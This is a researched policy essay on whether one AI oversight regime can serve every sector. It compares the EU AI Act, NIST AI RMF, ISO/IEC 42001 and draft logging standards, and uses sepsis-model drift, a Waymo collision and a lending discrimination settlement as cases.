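# Can One Oversight System Serve Every Sector That Uses AI?

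## The question and the parts of an oversight system

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. Some have written rules for AI that apply across fields, including hospitals, banks and cars. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024. Others leave AI to the existing regulators of single fields, such as medical devices or road vehicles, which have their own tests, records and reporting forms. The EU does both. How much of this work different fields can share is still debated, and depends on whether the same logs, tests and incident forms would reveal the harms particular to each field.

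Those harms differ a good deal. Hospitals, for example, try to catch sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, early by using software that scores each patient's risk. This software can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, researchers trained a model on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and ran it on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 of the later patients, about 11 of whom would have sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than its earlier performance would suggest. Specialists call the cause drift, which is a change after deployment in a system's inputs or in how those inputs relate to the outcome. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* gives two main sources of drift in medicine, a change in the patients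 and a change in how common the condition is.

A driverless car can cause harm in a second. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with no safety operator aboard struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation. Its summary, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), says the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and, by Waymo's report, suffered minor injuries. Nobody disputes the collision, but it is less clear whether the car did anything wrong. Waymo maintains that the car performed exactly as planned, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

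The lender is Earnest Operations, a US student loan company that agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts. Earnest's model used the average loan default rate for an applicant's school. According to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025), the state alleged that this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be denied loans or offered worse terms, an effect lawyers call disparate impact. The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for this effect.

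Of the three failures, an accident form would have caught only the collision, because the other two models don't produce accidents. In a single patient's chart, a case of sepsis that the model missed looks like an ordinary late diagnosis, and a single refused loan looks like any other. These faults appear only when someone compares many patients' scores with their later diagnoses, or many applicants' results by race or ethnicity.

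### Logging, evaluation and incident reporting

Oversight infrastructure, meaning the logs, tests, forms and receiving bodies through which people watch AI systems, has three functions.

Logging is the automatic storing of what a system took in and put out while people used it. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, propose that a log hold the inputs, the outputs, the system's confidence, the model version, the data sources it drew on and any outside action it took. For example, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, used the scores that a widely used commercial sepsis model had given patients to count its alerts. Between three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case, alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients.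 Nurses at the University of Michigan had complained of too many alerts, and the university paused them in April 2020. The count fits the nurses' complaint but doesn't show whether the alerts were wrong, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients, and Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy.

Evaluation measures accuracy by running a system on cases with known answers, before release and again afterwards. In *AEGIS*, a scheme for governing medical AI that changes after release, researchers assessed a sepsis model 11 times on the same 4,067 patients. Their rule rejected any version whose sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, fell below 0.65. They meant the exercise to show how the rule behaves, not that the model is fit for patients.

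However, a fixed test set can show only whether the model has changed, not whether the patients have. *AEGIS* therefore includes a separate drift score, and other researchers collect data from hospitals where the model is in use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* uses data collected in real time just after each site switched on the new model.

Incident reporting means telling someone outside the organisation about a harm, whether or not the report is required. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened, and on 28 January filed the report that a standing federal order requires. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, so one child's minor injury led to scrutiny of the whole fleet, an estimated 3,067 vehicles. But someone has to recognise an incident before they can report it. Bisconti and Galisai point out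 that investigators often discover AI incidents and near misses only when they go back through the logs.

### Horizontal frameworks and sector regulators

A horizontal framework is a law, standard or guideline that applies to AI whatever the field of use. The EU's AI Act is one, as are two sets of management rules for organisations, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The case for writing rules this way rests on traits that AI systems share. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) lists the traits that the European Commission relied on when it proposed the Act: opacity, complexity, autonomous behaviour, unpredictability as a system adapts, and dependence on data. A lender's model and a sepsis model may well share most of these traits, even though the harms they can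 cause are almost entirely different.

A sector regulator is an authority responsible for one field, and it usually had its powers long before AI arrived. It can demand reports, investigate and press for changes, and it knows what to ask. In the Waymo case, NHTSA set out to examine whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, how Waymo intended it to behave in school zones, and what Waymo did after the impact. Some authorities that act on AI are not sector regulators. The Massachusetts Attorney General, for example, enforces consumer-protection and anti-discrimination law across all trades, and issued an advisory in April 2024 that those laws apply to AI as they do to anything else.

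### How the EU AI Act is built

The AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans some practices, places strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, imposes transparency duties on some others and leaves the rest alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

The amended text of *Article 6* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass a third-party assessment before sale. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. A provider can avoid this second classification by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for instance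 because it does only a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people. The rules for Annex III uses apply from December 2027 and those for Annex I products from August 2028.

The European Union's AI Act, the leading horizontal law, treats the three harms differently. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use. A sepsis warning sold as a medical device comes under Annex I, Section A, whose product laws apply together with the Act. Motor vehicles are in Section B, according to *Annex I* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act so that Section B systems follow their own sector's law and for most purposes are not directly subject to the Act. Cars are therefore left mostly to vehicle regulators.

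The Act sets broad requirements for the systems it covers, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and appropriate accuracy. Harmonised standards fill in the detail. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request, and a standard gains its legal effect when the EU's Official Journal cites it. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that its system meets the Act's requirements. *Article 40* on artificialintelligenceact.eu limits this presumption to the requirements the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai describe the effect as a shift in the burden of evidence. The provider still has to comply, but it can point to a shared method instead of defending its own line by line.

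Most of this layer does not exist yet. CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, came out that month, while the others were still in development.

### Five questions for any oversight scheme

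Regulators in different fields use different words for similar things, which makes their systems hard to compare. Five questions get around this.

1. What is the unit of observation? A record can describe one event, one person, or a whole population over time. A crash report describes an event. Drift in a sepsis model shows up only in a population. Lending is awkward, because the lender makes one record per applicant while the harm exists only in the comparison between groups.

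2. What is the trigger, the condition that makes something recordable or reportable? A collision supplies its own. For drift, somebody has to choose a number beforehand, as the designers of *AEGIS* did when they put the alarm for major drift at a score of 0.90. At Earnest, if the state's account is right, there was no trigger for unequal treatment, since the company was not testing for it.

3. Which fields does the record contain? An incident schema is the fixed set of fields that a report of harm must or may contain, and what it leaves out nobody can analyse later. Diagnoses and applicants' ethnicity are obvious candidates. So is exposure data, the miles driven or patients scored, without which a count of harms cannot become a rate. Some fields are legally delicate: the EU's 2026 amendments had to widen an exceptional permission to process sensitive personal data so that more companies could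 look for bias.

4. Who sets the pass mark, the measured value that a system must reach to be acceptable? The Act's demand for appropriate accuracy contains no number. An article in the Network Law Review makes the case that both the metric and the threshold have to depend on the use, since one uniform figure would be too strict for some applications and too lenient for others. In the two sepsis studies the researchers worked with figures of their own, a floor of 0.65 in one and a benchmark of 60% sensitivity in the other.

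5. Who receives the record, and can they act on it? The University of Michigan could pause its own alerts, but it had no power over the other hospitals that used the same model. The Network Law Review article describes the general problem: harm tends to surface with the organisation that uses a system, while the fix often lies with the company that built it. A record that stops at the hospital may never reach anyone who can change the model.

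### Three answers

Some governments favour one system for all fields. Park places the EU in this group, along with Canada, Brazil and South Korea, which modelled their AI bills on the EU's. On this view, AI's harms come from traits that AI systems share, so the same duties on fairness, transparency, oversight, accuracy and security should apply wherever those harms occur.

Others would leave oversight to sector regulators alone. Park calls this approach context-specific and attributes it to the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Switzerland. He favours it himself, though he wants common international standards for measurement. Supporters think that harms from AI mostly repeat problems a field already knows, and that new harms need rules fitted to that field. The British government's 2023 white paper focuses on outcomes in particular applications: "We will not assign rules or risk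 levels to entire sectors or technologies." The two approaches can be hard to separate. Park treats the NIST framework as context-specific because one of its four steps has an organisation work out its own context and identify the risks there, but the framework is also horizontal in that it applies in any field.

The remaining answer is a common core with sector profiles, documents that each adapt a horizontal framework to one field by adding that field's metrics, pass marks and duties. Bisconti and Galisai, who hold this position, would have horizontal standards define families of tests, such as tests of how a system performs on unfamiliar data, without setting any thresholds. A clinical profile would then set the minimum sensitivity for triage, and a rail profile would use the same tests with entirely different limits. The Network Law Review article takes a similar position but gives sectors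 a larger role, with standards written mainly at sector level and a body in each country to coordinate the authorities. Bisconti and Galisai also see a need for coordination, because under a layered system each authority may assume that a given control is the other's job.

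## NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001: management rules for any organisation

Any organisation can adopt the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, whether it builds AI or only uses it. NIST, a US federal agency that works on measurement and technical guidance, published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December of that year. Neither is a law. Both deal mostly with how an organisation runs its AI work and leave the organisation to decide how well an AI system has to perform.

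### The NIST framework

Congress called for the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes the framework as "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". An organisation can adopt all or part of it, and NIST doesn't inspect or certify those that do.

Its core is a list of 72 outcomes, called subcategories, under four functions. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) gives them in full.

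- Govern (19 subcategories) is about the organisation itself: who is responsible for what, how staff are to learn about AI risks, how the organisation keeps an inventory of its systems and how it handles suppliers.
- Map (18) is about one system in its setting, including its purpose, its users, the laws that apply and the people it might harm.
- Measure (22) is about testing the system before release and watching it afterwards.
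- Manage (13) is about acting on the results, for instance by deciding whether to go ahead, responding to failures or switching the system off.

The wording is broad. Under Measure 2.11, for example, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, but it chooses which groups to compare, which measure to use, and how large a gap matters. Even so, a lender that followed Measure 2.11 would have had to run some test for bias, which Massachusetts alleged that Earnest never did.

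Under Map 1.5, an organisation decides and documents how much risk it will tolerate. Under Measure 2.6, it then shows that the risk remaining in the system doesn't exceed that tolerance. NIST supplies no figure at either step, so the organisation judges its own system against its own limit. NIST is revising the framework, which could change some of these details.

### ISO/IEC 42001

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard for AI, and it shares its clause structure with ISO standards for other subjects, including ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. An organisation can hire an independent body to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate, which covers the management system but not any particular AI product.

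India has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Under the standard, an organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assesses its AI risks against them, and assesses how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. Then it picks controls, which are measures that reduce or otherwise change a risk, and compares them with a reference list in Annex A.

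That list has 38 controls in nine groups, from AI policy to relations with suppliers. None is compulsory in itself. The organisation writes a "statement of applicability" that names the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. For example, a company might leave out the controls on model design and explain that it only buys AI.

After that, the organisation monitors its systems, audits itself at planned intervals, has top management review the results, and corrects any problems. An outside auditor also checks whether the organisation meets the standard's requirements, follows its own documents, and can show evidence of both.

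ISO/IEC 42001 may soon have a European edition. CEN and CENELEC put a draft out for formal enquiry in November 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*. The European edition would have no legal effect under the AI Act until the Official Journal cited it.

### Logs, tests and incidents

**Logs.** None of NIST's 72 subcategories mentions event logs. The closest is Measure 2.4, on monitoring a system's behaviour in production, which would be hard to do without some record. Under control A.6.2.8 of ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation decides when to keep event logs, but must keep them "at the minimum when the AI system is in use". The accompanying guidance suggests recording the time of each use, the data the system worked on and any outputs outside its intended range. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers only logging.

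This leaves largely open what counts as one observation and which fields to record, and those choices can determine whether a harm is visible at all. When software misses a patient's sepsis, it has usually given that patient a low score, which is a normal output. A hospital that kept only abnormal outputs would lose that patient's record. To find the miss, it would have to keep every score and link it to the later diagnosis. Neither document goes into that much detail.

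The NIST AI RMF covers testing more fully than ISO/IEC 42001. Under Measure 2.1, an organisation documents its test sets and metrics, and under Measure 2.3 it demonstrates performance in conditions similar to those of actual use. Under control A.6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation defines its own tests and the criteria for using them. The ISO guidance mentions acceptable error rates and test data that represent the intended use, but gives no rates.

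NIST runs an online Metrology Center, a collection of metrics and tools from which organisations can choose. It says that listing a method there does not mean the agency endorses it or judges it suitable for a given purpose. In August 2026, NIST (2026) also published a draft framework for AI evaluation, open for comment until 6 October.

Under NIST's Manage 4.3, an organisation tells "relevant AI actors, including affected communities" about incidents and errors, and follows a process for tracking them. In ISO/IEC 42001, control A.8.3 gives outsiders a way to report harm to the organisation, and A.8.4 has the organisation plan how it will tell users about incidents. Neither document sets a level of harm at which reporting begins or creates a public body to receive the reports.

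According to the guidance on A.8.4, laws and contracts may determine which incidents an organisation must report, how quickly, to which authority and in what detail. Such requirements answer three of the five questions, those about the trigger, the fields and the recipient. An organisation with no such requirements answers them itself.

### A CV-screening tool and a sepsis warning

In this invented example, an employer uses a tool that scores CVs and passes the best to a recruiter, and a hospital uses software that warns of sepsis. Each follows both frameworks in good faith and might make the choices below. The hospital's pass mark is the one in *AEGIS*.

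| | CV-screening tool | Sepsis warning |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of observation | One quarter's applicants | One month's patients |
| Trigger for a review | Ratio below the pass mark in any quarter | Sensitivity below the pass mark two months running |
| Fields in the log | CV, score, shortlisted or not, applicant's sex if given | Vital signs, score, time of alert, later diagnosis |
| Pass mark | Women's shortlisting rate at least 80% of men's | Catches at least 65% of sepsis cases |
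| Who receives the result | Head of recruitment | Patient safety committee |

The 80% pass mark comes from a rule of thumb for hiring that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. In one quarter, 600 men and 400 women apply, and the tool shortlists 120 of the men (20%) and 68 of the women (17%). The ratio of those rates is 85%, so the tool passes, but it would fail with a pass mark of 90%. The hospital's software catches 68 of 100 sepsis cases in a month, so it passes with a pass mark of 65% but would fail with one of 70%.

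These records would not show whether the CV tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job, or whether it marks down older applicants. The hospital's pass mark does not account for false alarms, yet both organisations could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

An auditor could still find many faults if either organisation were careless. The hospital might never have written down its criteria, or might have written them down and then skipped the tests. The employer might have dropped the control on event logs without giving a reason, or identified unfair treatment of older applicants as a risk in its impact assessment and then done nothing about it. The standard also calls for monitoring methods that give valid results, so an auditor could challenge a test that reused the model's training data. Where a law sets a limit, an auditor can ask how the organisation meets it.

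But the standard gives an auditor no basis for telling the hospital that 65% is too low. The auditor also couldn't insist that the employer compare age groups if the employer had assessed that risk and documented sensible reasons for ranking it low. The NIST framework has no auditor at all unless a customer or regulator chooses to act as one.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the pass mark. The ISO/IEC 42001 guidance illustrates the choice with the F1 score, a single figure that combines missed cases and false alarms:

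F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of real cases caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of cases missed. Suppose a hospital tests two sepsis models on the same patients, 100 of whom have sepsis. Model A catches 70 of them and raises 180 false alarms. Model B catches 40 and raises 60. Both have an F1 score of 0.40, so a hospital with a pass mark of 0.40 would accept either, although Model B misses twice as many patients with sepsis. The guidance ties the choice of F1 to an organisation's own assessment of how serious misses and false alarms are. An auditor could ask to see that assessment, and a hospital that had done it properly would probably have picked a different metric.

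### Sector profiles

NIST expected that a general framework would need adapting. *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) describes "use-case profiles", which adapt the framework to one setting based on that setting's requirements and the risk its users will accept. Its examples are hiring and fair housing. A hiring profile could name the groups an employer should compare and set the gap that counts as too large, which would remove much of the employer's freedom in the example above. NIST sets no template, so how much a profile specifies depends on who writes it.

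Some profiles cut across sectors instead. The Generative AI Profile, by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, covers one kind of technology wherever people use it.

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework is probably the most detailed sector profile so far. The US Treasury released it with a glossary of AI terms on 19 February 2026, according to ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026). The partnership behind it included executives from over 100 financial institutions, as well as federal and state regulators (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026). The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, helped develop it. The framework creates no new legal duties, but ZwillGen, a law firm, expects examiners, internal auditors and contract parties to refer to it anyway.

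The financial profile has 230 control objectives, about three for each of NIST's 72 subcategories. For example, NIST's Measure 2.10 is a single line under which an organisation examines and documents a system's privacy risk. The profile splits that line into several numbered controls, including Measure 2.10.3, which the law firm Taft discusses on Mondaq. Another firm, Lowenstein Sandler, describes many of the profile's controls as tied to specific system behaviours, an assigned owner and evidence that should survive an audit.

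A bank could satisfy NIST's line with a memo, but with an assigned owner and a list of expected evidence, an examiner knows whom to ask and what to ask for.

So the profile adds duties and evidence, but it's less clear that it adds pass marks. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes it as scalable and flexible, for institutions of varying size and complexity. A control meant for both community banks and multinationals is unlikely to contain a fixed error rate. Banks also have their supervisors' guidance on model risk to follow.

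Work on critical infrastructure is at a much earlier stage. On 7 April 2026 NIST published a concept note by Sheh and Stanley (2026), *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, which covers AI in ordinary computer systems and in the industrial control systems that run physical equipment. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), the intended uses include AI optimisation systems that degrade gracefully in bad conditions and alert a human supervisor. NIST invited companies and standards bodies to join a group that will help shape the profile. Critical infrastructure covers several sectors with different regulators, so this profile may end up closer to the general framework than the financial one is.

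### Does adoption change anything?

Nobody seems to have shown that the NIST AI RMF works. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), NIST left evaluation to future work and encouraged users to check for themselves whether the framework had helped. The nine benefits it told users to expect, such as better documentation, a stronger risk culture and more information sharing, are all changes inside an organisation. These might lead to fewer missed diagnoses or fairer loan decisions, but NIST had no data on that. A NIST roadmap includes plans to develop ways of measuring the framework's effects.

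There appears to be no published study of whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification reduces harm either. Such a study would be difficult because careful organisations may be the first to seek a certificate, and a simple comparison would then overstate the standard's effect. Each organisation also chooses its own metrics, so researchers can't pool an employer's shortlisting ratio with a hospital's sensitivity, and even two hospitals may have measured different things. A fair test would need something like a group of hospitals running the same sepsis model, some certified and some not, with missed cases counted the same way at all of them.

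The lack of evidence doesn't show that the frameworks fail. An organisation that has to list its AI systems, name someone responsible and write down its tests may well find problems it would otherwise miss, but for now this is only a reasonable expectation.

### What a management standard is for

Defenders reasonably reply to the complaint about missing pass marks that a management standard is meant to organise work, not set limits. ISO 9001 doesn't specify how strong a bolt should be, and few people criticise it for that.

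Both documents leave room for rules set elsewhere. NIST tells organisations to follow the risk criteria that their sector, profession or regulator has already set, and to define a "reasonable risk tolerance" only where none exist. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 calls it essential to integrate the standard with generic or sector-specific ones, and gives medical device software as an example. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) places both documents in a layer of standards, beneath the law and above layers for assessment procedures, tools and metrics, and certification. Agarwal and Nene also criticise NIST's framework and the EU AI Act for lacking the detailed procedures needed for consistent use across sectors.

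The reply correctly describes the purpose of these documents, but it depends on somebody else setting the limit. A hospital can look to medical device rules and clinical evidence, while the employer has less guidance. Discrimination law applies to the employer, and in the EU the AI Act will too, but the Act sets no figure for accuracy. Until a regulator or a profile supplies one, the employer sets its own. NIST acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where questions about how much risk is tolerable remain unresolved.

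## ISO/IEC 24970 and Article 12: one logging standard for all AI systems

Logging looks like the easiest part of oversight to share, because it doesn't require sectors to agree on how well a system must perform. A hospital and a bank can accept very different error rates and still both record what their software did and when. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act rests on this idea and applies the same logging duty to most high-risk AI systems. Standards bodies are writing two standards to fill in the detail, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1.

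### What the Act requires

Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes for these logs. They should help people spot when the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or has changed substantially since its assessment. They should also help the provider, usually the company that built the system, follow its performance after sale, and help the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor it from day to day.

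Article 12 does not list the data fields that most systems must log. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, a guide to the Act for engineers, says the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, so a provider has to work it out from the system's purpose. A company selling sepsis software could therefore argue that it complies by logging alerts and leaving out low scores, including those of patients whose sepsis the software missed.

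The exception is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a street camera with a police watchlist. The log of such a system must contain at least:

- the start and end of each period of use, with date and time
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

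These fields would make little sense elsewhere, since a credit model doesn't search a database of faces or produce matches. So the EU's horizontal law already contains a rule for one particular use, the only one for which lawmakers specified the log fields.

Article 19 of the Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, also requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers must keep logs for at least six months too, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The Act has another sector-specific rule for banks and other financial institutions that provide AI systems. These institutions keep the logs with the records they already hold under financial services law.

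Cars, and since the 2026 amendments machinery, follow the law of their own sector instead of these rules. For other regulated products, such as medical devices, the Commission has until August 2027 to decide where sector law protects people well enough to replace parts of the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments, shows that this power extends to Articles 12 and 19 but not to Article 26, so a hospital would still have to store logs even if the Commission relaxed the vendor's duty to do so.

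### Two drafts, one built on the other

ISO/IEC 24970 is meant for AI systems of every kind, whether or not the Act classes them as high-risk. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European copy of a draft that ISO put to a vote that November, describes a log as a series of entries, each capturing one event, condition, input, output or decision. An entry can have five parts:

- a timestamp
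- a source identifier, showing which component or person produced the entry
- an event code, such as "error", "inference" or "user override"
- the data itself, for example the input and output values
- a severity level, which helps people filter the log.

An annex gives an example of a full data structure, but it is informative, meaning that nobody has to follow it. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by a German engineering association, notes that the draft imposes no fixed schema.

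Three kinds of events can trigger a log entry. One is ordinary operation, including software errors and unusual inputs. Another is automated monitoring, when a separate check finds possible bias, drift or an attack. The last is human oversight, such as an operator stepping in.

The draft does not settle which of these occurrences a given system has to log. Under its design clause, the provider considers risk when choosing which events to detect, which of those are relevant, and which of the relevant ones to record. To assess risk, the provider turns to a separate standard, such as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, also a draft, which requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels. The decision therefore ultimately rests on the provider's own judgement, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001.

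Suppose a sepsis vendor's risk assessment covers the danger of tiring nurses with false alarms but overlooks patients whom the software misses. The vendor could log every alert, leave out every low score, and still follow the logging draft. An auditor would have to challenge the risk assessment, because the log correctly reflects it. The draft gives the auditor some help by requiring the provider to explain and justify in its technical documentation how it chose the events, how precise its timestamps are, and what it left out for privacy. The draft's introduction also states that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running.

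The European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects this general method to the AI Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO and IEC write the technical specification, and CEN and CENELEC build on it and add an annex that maps their standard to the Act's articles. That mapping would give providers a presumption of conformity. The arrangement follows a 1991 cooperation agreement between ISO and CEN meant to avoid duplicate work.

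CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the version of prEN 18229-1 that went out for comment in May 2026, sorts events by the purposes in Article 12. Its scope is "not specific to any particular sector", but it has a separate clause on remote biometric identification, with a heading for each item on the Act's list.

It also defines traceability, saying that logs should allow an authority or the provider to verify that a system was running as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. This tests whether the system worked as approved. Even if its software stays the same, a sepsis model can pass this test every day while missing more and more patients because the patient population has changed.

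Neither standard has legal effect under the Act yet. In June 2026 Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft but prEN 18229-1 only the comment stage. Publication of ISO/IEC 24970 may be close, since ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* is labelled a final draft and a project entry by the German standards institute, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the standard a 2026 date. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish prEN 18229-1 at the end of May 2027 and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 two weeks later, about six months before the first high-risk rules apply. Both would still have to be cited in the Official Journal.

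### One record for three systems

The invented records below use the same six fields for a face match on a police camera, a sepsis warning and a refused loan. The last row lists what an investigator would still need in each case.

| | Biometric match | Sepsis warning | Credit refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 17:42:07 | 14 March 2028, 03:10:00 | 14 March 2028, 11:25:31 |
| Model version | Face 4.2 | Sepsis 2.7 | Credit 9.1 |
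| Input reference | Camera frame 88213 | Patient data set 5521 | Application 30977 |
| Output | Match with watchlist entry 417 | Alert sent | Refused |
| Confidence | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Human action | Officer confirmed match | Nurse dismissed alert | None |
| Still missing | Who the person really was; which watchlist; which officer; how many faces the system searched | Whether the patient had sepsis; what happened to patients with no alert | The reasons; the applicant's ethnicity; how similar applicants fared; whether the applicant would have repaid |

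A shared format does not guarantee that values in the same field mean the same thing. In the confidence field, the 0.93 measures how alike two faces look, the 0.71 is a risk score for sepsis, and the 0.22 is the estimated chance that the applicant will default, which this lender considers too high. An analyst who pooled the three logs and searched for low-confidence decisions would find the loan refusal, even though the 0.22 does not indicate low confidence in that decision.

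The biometric record doesn't meet even the Act's requirements, because it omits the reference database, the start and end of use, and the officer's name. Adding these would help an investigator reconstruct one wrong match, but it wouldn't give an error rate. Suppose 50,000 people walk past the camera in a day, and the system wrongly flags five of them and correctly flags two who are on the watchlist. The log would show seven matches. The police couldn't tell that most were wrong without knowing who the seven people were, and they couldn't calculate the error rate of one in 10,000 without also knowing how many people walked past.

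The Act's list covers only inputs that led to a match, so a wanted person whom the system failed to recognise might not appear in the logs. This limit is reasonable, because the alternative is to store the face of everyone who walked past. A count of the faces scanned would supply the exposure data without storing anyone's picture, but the Act's minimum doesn't include one.

For the loan, the input reference may be the weakest field. At Earnest, the student lender that settled with Massachusetts, the disputed variable was the average default rate for an applicant's school. That rate changes from year to year. If the lender's log points to a table that staff later update, an investigator who follows the reference will find a different number from the one the model used.

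### Joining the log to outcomes

In the sepsis and credit cases the missing facts are mostly in other records, and without them even a perfect log can hide a failure. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients in January and 1,000 in June. In both months 60 develop sepsis and the software sends alerts for 120 patients. The logs look the same, but the diagnoses tell them apart:

| | January | June |
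|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 120 | 120 |
| Of those, patients with sepsis | 42 | 30 |
| Share of the 60 sepsis cases caught | 70% | 50% |

With the 65% pass mark from *AEGIS*, the software passes in January and fails in June, but nobody could learn this from the log alone. A log records the inputs, so it can reveal a change in them, such as older patients or a new laboratory test. If the inputs look the same but their relationship to the disease has changed, only the diagnoses will show it.

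This problem is harder in lending. A bank can eventually compare its scores with the repayment histories of people it lent to, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, though a credit bureau might know how they handled other loans. Unequal treatment is easier to detect because that requires only the decisions and the applicants' ethnicity, but a lender may not have the ethnicity data.

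The deployer is usually best placed to join the records. The hospital has the diagnoses, the police know whom they stopped, and the bank has the repayments. The provider often has none of these, although it has to monitor the system after sale. Deployers must tell providers and authorities about risks and incidents, but a hospital that has never compared scores with diagnoses can't report the problems that only this comparison would reveal.

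Privacy law limits who else can do it. The EU's data protection rules apply to personal data in logs and are especially strict about information such as health and ethnicity. The AI Act's exception for finding and correcting bias, now in Article 4a, covers deployers as well as providers. An organisation may use such sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must restrict access, delete the data once it has corrected the bias, and not pass the data to anyone else. The article allows deployers to check for bias but does not require them to.

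A bank that bought its credit model could therefore test it for ethnic bias but could not send the seller the data behind the test. It could probably send the results, such as the refusal rate for each group. Those might be enough to prompt a repair but not enough for the seller to find the cause. The exception would not cover a hospital checking how many sepsis cases its software missed, because that tests accuracy, not bias. The hospital would need another legal basis.

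The ISO/IEC draft foresees that organisations will collect logs from many AI systems, possibly after de-identifying them, which means removing the link between a record and a person. This protects patients but also removes the link to their diagnoses. Each hospital could avoid this by replacing patient numbers with codes, keeping the key, matching the scores to the diagnoses itself, and then sending the vendor only the codes, scores, times and diagnoses. The vendor could then calculate the share of cases caught at every hospital without receiving any names.

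Hospitals would still have to agree on a definition of sepsis, and a patient with an unusual history might be recognisable even without a name. The vendor would also have to qualify for access, which, according to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft allows only for recipients that have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. Each hospital would be doing extra work mostly for the benefit of others, so some might not do it unless a regulator or a contract required it.

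Health care also has its own draft logging standard, CEN's *Health informatics* (2026), which covers audit trails for electronic health records. These trails track what people do with a patient's information. One might show that a nurse opened the patient's chart four minutes after the alert. To use the trail, an investigator would have to match it with the AI system's log, which requires a common patient identifier and synchronized clocks.

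### How long to keep a log

Six months of logs is ample for sepsis, which doctors usually confirm or rule out within days. It is short for a loan, because a borrower may take years to default, and it may be short for a wrongful arrest if the case takes a long time to reach court.

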